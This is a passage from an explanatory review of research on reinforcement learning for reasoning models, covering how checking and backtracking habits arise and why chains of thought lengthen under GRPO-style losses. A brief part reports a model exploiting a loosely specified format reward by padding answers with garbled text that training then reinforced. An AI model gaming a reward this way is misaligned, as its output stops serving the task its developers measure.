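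Memory of one benchmark can't fully explain why spurious rewards help, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. The cleanest test of the starting model's role comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after some mid-training. Both learned from identical recorded answers and random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the difference must come from what mid-training had changed in the model.

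### Can reinforcement learning build something new?

On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning seems to select among abilities the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known statement of that view. It compares models before and after training and argues that the base model catches up with the trained one when given enough attempts at each problem.

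Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the outcome depends on how hard the training problems are for the particular model. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its final answer were right.

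On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but never raised pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call these problems the edge of competence. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not give the same benefit. As with Ring-Zero's pass@1024, though, the rise could mean that training made a very rare success common.

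Their other experiments varied the pretraining and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The team put the same underlying arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school, and pretrained models almost entirely on one of them. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest two-operation examples, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

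### Putting known skills together

A model might also gain a new ability by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model has to predict what a string of letters becomes after a series of transformations. It might know how to reverse a string and how to double each letter, for instance, but not how to do one after the other. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach the combination. They count this as a new skill and compare it to the way people build complex skills from simple ones.

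Larger models show a similar effect with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% for the same model trained on separate problems. With 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with tree shapes that were not in the training data, although some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

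These two studies show that a model can use its skills on problems that are longer or arranged differently from those it practised. They are weaker evidence that the base model couldn't already combine those skills, because each study mainly compares the test problems with those used in reinforcement learning.

Other experiments found much less generalization. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually could not solve problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained models on two puzzles, one about scheduling and one about number sequences. Scores improved, but often because the models had learned superficial shortcuts.

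Part of the disagreement arises because *OMEGA* trained models on the skills in isolation, whereas *Composition-RL* trained them on the combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

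Practising the combination during reinforcement learning isn't always enough either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers, so that it could not rely on familiar sums. After fine-tuning on single problems and two-part chains, the model learned from reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. When it was fine-tuned only on single problems, it had the separate skills but made no progress on the longer chains. The team notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning started with three-part chains. If the model almost never solved one, it had almost no successes to learn from, and two-part chains might have provided some.

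The same team more directly varied the methods a model knew at the start. Some problems gave a number and a list of operations to apply, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Models that had seen only one method in fine-tuning never invented the other, and their accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 50–60% under reinforcement learning. A model that had seen both methods chose between them at random at first, but it learned which to use and reached at least 95%.

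Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained their models for 500 to 1,000 steps, so they cannot rule out that longer training on hard problems may go further. They cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning in which new reasoning abilities appear to emerge.

### What these experiments establish about cause

Gandhi and colleagues used examples to change Llama's starting habits but kept the puzzle, reward and algorithm the same, and Llama then learned like Qwen. The starting habits were therefore a cause of the different outcomes, at least for this pair of models on this puzzle. The result also counts against the idea that a shared training method produces the same behaviours in any model. The task still mattered, because training kept only some of the habits supplied by the examples.

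In these experiments, language models wrote or rewrote the text that carried the habits: Claude for the priming, a Qwen model for the OpenWebMath sets, and several older models for the worked problems in *Echo Chamber*. The results show what happens once a model has a habit, whoever wrote the examples, but they don't show whether Qwen originally got its habits from people.

The conclusions are also limited by scale, because the models with fully controlled pretraining have at most 1 billion parameters. In *Echo Chamber*, the preferred style changed between 150 million and 1 billion. A large model pretrained on the open web has probably seen at least a few examples of most strategies that people write down, so it may rarely resemble a small model that has seen only one. Countdown also makes it easy to test an attempt and try another, so it is a poor guide to problems where a mistake becomes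 apparent only much later.

A short run can also make a rare habit look like a missing one. In the simple model from earlier, where $p$ is the share of responses that contain a habit, suppose that each update moves the log-odds of $p$ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The time for the habit to spread from a share $p_0$ to half of all responses is then proportional to

$$\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

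This comes to about 25 for a habit that starts in 5% of responses and about 210 for one that starts in 0.5%, so the rarer habit takes more than eight times as long. Real algorithms rescale the rewards, so the exact ratio would not carry over. But Gandhi and colleagues trained for only 250 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Zeng and colleagues saw verification become more common in a larger Llama base model without priming, so Llama-3.2-3B might have developed the habit on its own with more time or easier puzzles.

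## Why might the tasks themselves favour checking and backtracking?

A few worked examples were enough to make Llama learn like Qwen, but only because Countdown rewards the habits in those examples, such as checking and backtracking. Many other tasks should reward the same habits, because any model can easily go wrong in a long solution.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a solver gets each one right 95% of the time. If one wrong step ruins the result and the errors are independent, the whole solution is right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now let the solver check each step. The check catches 70% of wrong steps but also flags 5% of correct ones, and the solver redoes each flagged step once, without checking it again. Write $p$ for the reliability of a step, $c$ for the share of errors the check catches and $f$ for the share of correct steps it wrongly flags. A step ends up correct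 if it was right and passed the check, or if the solver flagged it and got it right on the retry:

$$p' = p(1-f) + \left[pf + (1-p)c\right]p.$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.9025 + 0.0825 × 0.95, or about 98.1%. Twenty such steps all succeed about 68% of the time. Retrying adds roughly 8% more attempts at steps, on top of the work of checking.

Rearranging the formula gives the improvement in a single step:

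$$p' - p = p(1-p)(c-f).$$

So a check helps whenever it flags wrong steps more often than right ones, though it helps very little once a solver is nearly perfect. The checks that models make may well be good enough to help. If Olmo 3 redid a step every time it wrote "wait", the 36% would rise to about 58% with the hit and false-alarm rates that Kou and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning, and to 47% with the base model's rates.

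All this assumes that a retry is as reliable as a first attempt, which is often false. A solver that has misremembered a rule will probably apply it wrongly again. If retries never repaired a real error, checking would lower the success rate from 36% to 34%, because the solver would still occasionally spoil a correct step by redoing it. With these numbers, checking raises the success rate once retries repair more than about 7% of the errors caught.

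Backtracking saves work because it keeps the correct steps made before an error. If a solver recognises every error and gets each step right with probability $p$, but checks only the final answer and starts again after each failure, it needs $n/p^n$ steps on average to complete an $n$-step solution. If it checks each step and returns to the last good one after an error, it needs $n/p$. With $p = 0.95$, backtracking reduces the average from 56 steps to 21 for a 20-step solution, and from about 17,000 to 105 for a 100-step solution.

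Tasks differ greatly in how well a solver can check its answers. Substituting a root into an equation or running a program gives a high $c$ and a low $f$. A half-remembered date has no comparable test, and a solver taking a second look may flag right and wrong answers about equally often. If task structure explains the shared habits, they should be strongest on long problems with quick, reliable tests. Most of the mathematics and programming problems used in RLVR are of that kind.

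### A useful habit still has to appear

An advantage of this size doesn't guarantee that training will find the habit. In a simple model that biologists use for the spread of a gene variant, the share $x$ of responses that contain a behaviour changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A\,x(1-x),$$

where $A$ is the behaviour's advantage. If $A$ is 0.32, the gain in success from the 20-step example, a behaviour that starts in 5% of responses reaches half of them after about 9 units of time. One that starts in 0.001% takes about 36. This is kinder to rare habits than the calculation in the previous section, where rarity also weakened the push on the log-odds. But in both, a share of zero stays at zero.

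Smooth growth is also an idealisation, because training works from a limited number of samples. If a model answers each question 16 times, the chance that at least one answer contains the behaviour is

$$1-(1-x)^{16}.$$

In groups of 16 answers, a behaviour found in 10% of answers appears in 81% of groups. One found in 0.001% of answers appears in about 0.016% of groups, or one in 6,250. If its share had stayed the same, the rarer behaviour would have appeared about 53 times in the 5.3 million answers of R1-Zero's training, and about once in a 250-step run with batches of the same size. Such an answer reinforces the behaviour only if it succeeds where others in its group fail, but the effect can then be large. Under GRPO, the only correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. A few lucky samples could therefore make a rare behaviour more common, and whether they occur would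 vary from run to run.

Networks are less rigid than this arithmetic implies. A language model gives every token some probability, so nothing it could write has a share of exactly zero. Its behaviours also all depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one can make a related one more likely. For example, a model that learns to restate its answer may also become more likely to test it.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It treats thinking as actions that change only the agent's internal state. An agent with a perfect policy would never take these actions because it would already know what to do, but one that is still learning can benefit from them if they trigger skills it has but doesn't use unprompted. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the starting policy.

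### A theorem about dead ends

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that rewarding outcomes can teach backtracking where training on model solutions does not. They study search on a graph in which $W$ branches lead away from a fork and each ends in a leaf. One leaf is the target and the others are dead ends. Each branch contains a row of $K$ pairs of points, with $L$ parallel paths joining the two points of each pair. Pretraining has taught the solver which moves are legal, and the solver starts by choosing among them with equal probability, including moves back the way it came.

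Supervised fine-tuning then trains the solver only on shortest routes to the leaves. These all run forwards, so the solver learns to keep going forwards, while its behaviour when facing backwards stays as pretraining left it. After following a wrong branch to the end, it has to keep retreating at two successive points to get past each pair on the way out, with probabilities $L/(L+1)$ and $1/(L+1)$. With $L = 5$, it gets past one pair 14% of the time and past three in a row 0.27% of the time. Whenever it turns round, it goes straight back to the dead end because it has learned to keep going forwards.

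With RLVR, the solver learns from its own attempts, including those in which it spends a long time in wrong branches. The solver learns to go forwards when facing forwards and to keep retreating when facing backwards. Wei and Kim show that its search time grows in proportion to $WK$, whereas the supervised solver's grows like $WL^K$, exponentially in the branch length $K$. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 pairs, the RLVR solver's search time settled at about 900 steps.

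The proof also shows that, early in training, the signal at some points in the middle of a branch can discourage retreat, because a solver facing backwards there may be leaving a dead end or may have turned round by accident on the way to the target. As its forward movement becomes reliable, accidental turns disappear, and facing backwards becomes a sign that the branch has failed. In this model, a solver may have to learn to move forwards reliably before it can learn when to abandon a branch.

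Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning on the RLVR solver's routes, including the dead ends, teaches efficient backtracking, so the supervised solver fails because of its examples. Textbook solutions resemble the shortest routes, while R1's traces resemble the routes with dead ends.

Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to language models. The solver chooses each move based only on the previous one and ignores which target it has to find. A language model can read its whole working and may detect that it has tried something before. This could shorten the search considerably. If an outside program prevents the supervised solver from repeating a move, its search time falls from exponential to the order of $WKL$.

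The theorem also leaves out the difficulty of learning rare habits. Backward moves are already legal and fairly common after pretraining, while moves that pretraining has ruled out have a probability of zero. Wei and Kim show that the true gradient for a move is its advantage multiplied by its probability and by how often the solver reaches a point where it could make the move. But their solver learns from exact averages over all possible attempts, and its updates use only the direction of the gradient, not its size. A useful move that is very rare is therefore reinforced as quickly as a common one.

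The reward is also unusual because every attempt continues until it reaches the target, so the solver learns only from a penalty on length. Most zero-RL runs instead reward correct answers and cap the length. Wei and Kim expect a cap to have the same effect, but they don't prove it. They do establish that dead ends can make backtracking worth learning from results alone, provided the solver can already take a step back.

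### Changing an answer without writing anything

A theorem about a toy graph can't show how far real systems depend on human examples, but one way to test this is to look at systems that reason with less human language, or none. Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) varied the number of passes at random during training, so the model can give an answer after any number of them.

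Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this property to follow Huginn's leading answer over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, presented in 25 different orders. When the model was asked what starfish are classified as, its leading answer was first "fish" and later "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes and a different answer, which became the final one, later led for at least three. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. Questions with plausible wrong options also took about 54% more passes to settle than the same questions with obviously unrelated ones.

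Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, and that 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer. If the 34% is a relative difference, the model was right only about 39% of the time when it did not reverse. This doesn't show that reversing caused the higher accuracy, because the model may have reversed on different questions from those where it kept its first answer. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. But they sort the abandoned answers only by which wrong option they were, so it is unclear how often, if ever, the model gave up a correct one.

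A change in Huginn's leading answer also isn't enough to show backtracking, because there may be no line of reasoning to abandon. Huginn is trained to predict well after a few passes as well as after many, so it would naturally produce a crude guess and then a better one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for hidden intermediate steps in Huginn's arithmetic and found little evidence of them. Extra passes improved the model's score on grade-school word problems only slightly, and it remained far below what written working achieves.

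Huginn also learned from human writing. Geiping and colleagues trained it to predict the next token on 800 billion tokens of public web text, scientific writing, code and some instruction data, weighted heavily towards code and mathematics. The sources listed on the model's download page, tomg-group-umd's *huginn 0125*, include OpenMathInstruct, the worked solutions that Zhao and colleagues used in *Echo Chamber*. According to the same page, the developers did no fine-tuning or other training afterwards. Huginn therefore suggests that a model can revise an answer without words and without reinforcement learning, but it had as much human writing to learn from as many ordinary language models.

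### Search learned from scratch

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained small four-layer networks from random weights, with no pretraining, on puzzles made of statements of the form "A is B". The network has to pick which of two candidates it can reach from a starting name by following a chain of these statements. In training, the chains had three to six links.

The team compared several ways of working out the answer. Two "latent" networks fed their output back in as input for six rounds before answering, and learned only from correct final answers. A chain-of-thought network learned from examples of shortest proofs and wrote out such a proof before answering. All three did well on chains of the length they had practised. On chains of 7 to 12 links, the latent networks did best and the chain-of-thought network did worst of the five types tested.

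Tests of the networks' internals suggest why. The chain-of-thought network chose its first link partly by how many statements led into and out of each neighbouring name, an accidental pattern in how the puzzles are generated. The latent networks relied on such patterns much less. One of them kept a record of which names it could reach and extended it round by round. When Cheng and Zhang replaced this record with one from a version of the puzzle with two links swapped, the network often gave the answer to the altered puzzle. Swaps deep in the chain had this effect only in later rounds, as expected if the search moves outwards from the start.

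So a network can learn a search procedure that nobody demonstrated, from a task with almost no human language in it. But this search spreads along many links at once and never needs to backtrack. The task alone also didn't determine the method, since some networks trained on it learned a search and others learned shortcuts, depending on how they did their intermediate work.

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small maze onto targets, gives a closer parallel to backtracking. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game from scratch. "Model-free" means that its developers gave it no simulator for predicting the results of its moves.

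Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's activations at each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these readings trace routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network first forms a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. To test whether these plans guide its moves, the researchers altered the activations to favour the longer of two workable routes. The network walked the longer way in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed a box the longer way in 56–81%. Random alterations succeeded in 4–34% of cases.

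*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer account of how such a network abandons a route. Some sets of activations, which the paper calls path channels, each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. An obstacle produces a negative value, and the same weights carry it back along the path, erasing the last few steps and letting an alternative develop. Wiping the memory held in 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while wiping 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%.

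These networks may even have learned when to take more time. Taufeeque and colleagues recount that an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that it often pauses for a few moves before acting and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. Every move slightly reduces the reward, so a pause is worthwhile only if it leads to enough extra reward later to make up for the loss.

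Training can't reinforce an action that a network never samples, but it can build a plan inside the network, which isn't a sampled action, through many small changes to the weights. A Sokoban network can therefore start with random weights and no plans and learn to plan, as long as random play sometimes pushes a box onto a target. Each word of a written check is a sampled action, so training can't reinforce the check unless the model sometimes writes it. This makes Sokoban better evidence that a task can favour backtracking than that a language model would start writing out its backtracking without examples.

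It is uncertain how general the result is. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the weights that extend them in all five networks they examined, each trained from a different random start. But the five networks are similar, since they share an architecture and a game. The architecture also suits the puzzle, because it treats every square alike, passes information between neighbouring squares and repeats its calculation several times per move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a second game, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

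Even so, the Sokoban networks are the best evidence here that a task can produce backtracking without a human prior. They are weaker evidence about self-verification, because dropping a blocked route catches errors in an unfinished plan, and neither study shows a network testing a completed solution.

### Where AlphaZero's runs agree and differ

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its developers built in the search that looks ahead through possible moves, and its network learned to judge positions and to suggest moves worth searching. People sometimes cite AlphaZero as proof that a machine can rediscover human reasoning, but it did not discover search.

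AlphaZero is still a good test of whether a task leads people and machines to the same ideas. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations at many stages of training and found many, including threats and king safety. After about 128,000 of a million training steps, a formula predicting the network's evaluation from the pieces left on the board gave each piece close to its textbook value. The network learned piece values before subtler concepts such as mobility, much as beginners do, and the concepts developed similarly in a second run. There were also signs that the network, without the built-in search, looked at least one move ahead.

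This method is better at finding agreement than difference because it searches for concepts that people already have. It also shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses the information. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for differences and found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. AlphaZero also gives less weight than people do to having more pieces.

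AlphaZero also reached good openings by a different path from people. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measure the spread in bits. Converted into an equivalent number of equally popular moves, the spread rose from about 1.3 to 3.7 for people and fell from 20 to between 7 and 8 in three runs of AlphaZero.

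The runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. After a million training steps, two of four runs put about 90% of their probability on bringing out the king's knight, and the other two put nearly as much on advancing the rook's pawn. McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in quality between the replies. The game led separate runs to agree where one option was clearly better, as with the value of a queen, but chance determined which of two roughly equal options each run came to favour strongly.

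If the problems make language models alike, the models should all test their answers where testing helps, but differ in how they word the tests. The Mistral model from SimpleRL-Zoo may be an example, since it seems to have learned to check its work without the word "wait".

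## Why do the chains of thought grow longer?

Checking and backtracking make responses longer, so responses should lengthen as a model learns to do them. But Mistral-7B's responses also lengthened, although it learned neither, so something else can cause the growth. If a widely used algorithm favours long responses regardless of what the problems require, all the laboratories that use it will see responses lengthen.

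### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers, which divides each token's share of the update by the length of its answer. In the earlier example of eight answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so each token receives −0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058, a tenth of the penalty, if it is 1,000 tokens long. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. With an advantage of +1.73, each token receives 0.0173 in a 100-token answer and 0.00173 in a 1,000-token one.

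*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that GRPO teaches a model to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong, because it divides the loss by the answer's length. This bias may explain some of the growth in length that others interpreted as deeper reasoning. The paper proposes a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", which divides by a fixed constant instead and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

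The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO raised length and accuracy together, as in DeepSeek's curves for R1-Zero, but Dr. GRPO again limited the length.

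The PPO formula contains no such division, but the researchers found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those behind SimpleRL and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The early PPO reproductions are therefore not evidence that length grows without this bias.

The bias probably doesn't explain most of R1-Zero's growth, though. On 500 MATH questions, the average correct answer rose from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should favour brevity in correct answers. (A model can't know in advance which answers will be wrong, so a long-winded habit learned from failures could still spread to successes.)

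### Why Ring-Zero found the opposite

Tang and colleagues compared two losses on their 104-billion-parameter model. Summing over all tokens made responses grow, while averaging within each answer, which divides by its length, kept response length flat. The team used the sum early in training to encourage long reasoning, then switched to the average to prevent runaway growth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* instead treats division by length as a cause of such growth.

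*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, supports the view that division by length is a cause of longer chains of thought. It attributes an "unhealthy" growth in length on Qwen2.5-32B to this division, which barely penalises long answers full of gibberish and repetition. Dividing instead by the combined length of all the answers to a question made the growth steadier but added only one point to accuracy on AIME 2024.

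| Source and model | What the loss divides each answer's total by | Length during training |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its own length (GRPO) | Keeps growing after the reward levels off |
| | A fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | Grows, then steadies |
| Tang and colleagues, Ling-2.5 104B | Its own length | Flat |
| | Nothing | Grows |
| *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B | Its own length (GRPO) | Unhealthy growth |
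| | Combined length of the answers to the question | Steadier growth |

Tang and colleagues' summed loss keeps the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO drops, and it clips differently. But the standard deviation is the same for every answer to a question, so dividing by it can't favour long answers over short ones. The two papers compare pairs of losses that treat length in practically the same way, yet they get opposite results.

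A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has the same chance of stopping after every token, and training can change only that chance. Write $A_i$ for the advantage of answer $i$ and $L_i$ for its length. Ignoring clipping, an update makes answers longer when the following quantity is positive:

$$\text{fixed divisor: } \sum_i A_i L_i \qquad\qquad \text{own length: } -\sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}.$$

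Suppose two correct answers have 400 tokens each, three wrong ones have 100 and three have 1,000. With a fixed divisor the sum is about −520, so answers get shorter. When each answer is divided by its own length, the sum is about +0.01, so answers get longer. Both signs reverse if one correct answer has 100 tokens, the other has 1,000, and all six wrong ones have 400. This is because short answers have more influence on the direction when each is divided by its own length, and long answers have more with a fixed divisor. If correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, neither loss changes length on average.

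The disagreement may therefore come from the answers the models produced. The longest answers in *DAPO*'s run were often junk, and a loss that gives long answers their full weight discourages such junk. Ring-Zero's base model began with short responses, and its longer ones may have been correct more often, but this is conjecture because Tang and colleagues don't report the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They attribute the growth to the stronger signal that long correct answers accumulate under the sum, but long wrong answers also accumulate a stronger penalty.

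*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect of the loss depends on the model. *DAPO*'s rule generally gave better peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging within each answer was more stable on Qwen3-1.7B. The paper attributes the difference to how much answer lengths vary and how much longer wrong answers are than correct ones. Ring-Zero's curve may also be flat for a simpler reason. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that dividing by length makes the updates smaller as responses grow, so growth slows.

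### Longer answers to questions already solved

Tang and colleagues also tracked simple questions that their model answered correctly at the first attempt, and found that its answers kept getting longer. They call this length inertia, and suggest that the model learns to write more because this is a safer way to accumulate reward. But an answer in their set-up earns at most two points, whatever its length. Once all the sampled answers to a question earn full marks, training on that question can no longer favour the longer ones.

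Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain the growth more convincingly in *Anti-Length Shift*. They infer that habits learned on hard questions spill over to easy ones, because the same weights produce both sets of answers. Words such as "however" and "wait" became more common on easy and hard questions alike, though more so on hard ones. The same growth occurred under ordinary GRPO, which averages over the tokens within each answer, so summing over tokens isn't necessary for it. Fine-tuning on examples, which involved no reward, also lengthened the answers to solved questions.

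Much of this extra text is unnecessary. When every sampled answer to a question was correct, Wu and colleagues truncated any unusually long ones and rescored them, so an answer that had not finished by the cutoff lost its reward. They used this method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Its average response on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. DeepScaleR-Preview, which started from the same model and trained on the same problems, reached 40.3% with an average of 9,430 tokens.

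### Room to write and no reason to stop

The response window, the maximum length that training allows, also affects how long responses grow. When Tang and colleagues doubled it from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average response nearly doubled in length, but reward rose only marginally. They conclude that a model blindly fills whatever space it has. But Zhang and colleagues report runs in which responses settled well below the limit, at about 9,000 tokens in a 24,000-token window for Light-R1 and about 5,000 in a 16,000-token window for *DAPO*.

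The window, which is the limit on response length, normally discourages long responses because one that runs past it gets no credit for a correct answer. Widening the window eases that pressure, but it also lets responses that never stop run longer, so the average length can rise with no change in the reasoning. In Ring-Zero's main run, the team doubled the window every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens up to 64,000, so the run's length curve partly reflects that schedule.

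A loosely written format reward caused the clearest case of useless growth. In one version, Tang and colleagues required tags around the working but set no condition for how the response should end. Length climbed quickly while the reward stayed flat, and the team found endless garbled text after the answers. This text was not penalized, and when an answer was correct, training reinforced the garbled text along with it. The problem disappeared when the team also required tags around the answer and rewarded a response only if it stopped after the closing tag.

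Even the batch settings can reverse the trend. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 16 updates from each large batch of samples. Responses became shorter and scores fell. When they instead made one update per smaller batch, responses lengthened throughout training and scores did not fall.

Successful training also does not always lengthen responses. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on small sets of AIME problems made responses shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses also became shorter in two models whose early responses were long, sometimes repetitive, and often cut off by the length limit before reaching an answer.

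### When longer reasoning pays

The final version of Ring-Zero has three modes, which users select with an instruction. This lets readers compare short and long reasoning within one model. The last column gives results from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3% | 64.0% | 52.5% |
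| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9% | 88.1% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2% | 91.0% | 78.4% |

Longer reasoning helped most on the two exams where the low mode did worst. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because Tang and colleagues trained the low mode only on easy questions, so it had no practice at answering hard ones briefly.

Nohara and colleagues varied length during training instead, by penalising long responses to different degrees. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and was 19.5% with more than 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, accuracy was still rising at the longest length they tried. In most cases where accuracy fell, the model's most common answer to each question kept becoming more reliable, which can improve a majority vote, but more of its individual attempts gave a different answer.

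Comparing long and short responses is misleading if the questions differ in difficulty. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) finds that models use up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones. But *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer responses to the same problem were more often wrong. They typically contained an early mistake from which the model rarely recovered, however much it wrote. So a hard problem may need a long solution, even though an unusually long attempt at any given problem is more likely to be wrong.

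The useful length also depends on the model. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that, for Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes, the best length rises steadily from grade-school problems to the hardest in MATH. According to the theory in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), the best length falls as a model becomes more capable. If the task alone determined length, responses to a fixed set of problems might grow while a model learned to work through them, then shrink as it improved. Growth that continues after accuracy has levelled off is more likely to come from the training method.

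### How much the task explains

No experiment cleanly separates the effect of the task from that of the training method, but Ring-Zero's modes allow a rough estimate for competition mathematics. Across seven benchmarks, moving from low to medium mode added about 5,700 tokens and raised scores by 9 to 24 percentage points. Moving from medium to high added another 12,700 tokens but raised scores by at most 6 points. The task can plausibly explain growth from a few hundred tokens to several thousand. Most of the growth beyond that probably comes from the loss, the window and habits carried over from harder problems. The useful length is much shorter on easier problems. On MATH-500, Wu and colleagues' training cut their model's average length from 5,483 tokens to 1,423 and raised its score from 84.0% to 89.9%.

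The two causes interact. Longer answers can become more common because they succeed more often, but only if the loss allows that advantage to affect length, and Ring-Zero's averaged loss apparently did not. The choice of loss may matter less for accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on more than 400,000 hours of processor time, finds that how a loss combines tokens mainly affects how efficiently a model learns and has little effect on its eventual performance. Two laboratories could therefore reach similar accuracy with responses of very different lengths, or see the same rise in length for different reasons.

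## Do the shared behaviours do the same work in each model?

Two models can both write "wait" and redo a calculation, yet one may be correcting a mistake while the other confirms a result that was already right. Models can be similar in their words (the phrases they use), their acts (what they do in their working, such as recalculating a value), the effects of those acts on their answers, and the mechanisms (the computation inside the networks) that produce the acts. The reproductions of R1-Zero mostly measured words and acts.

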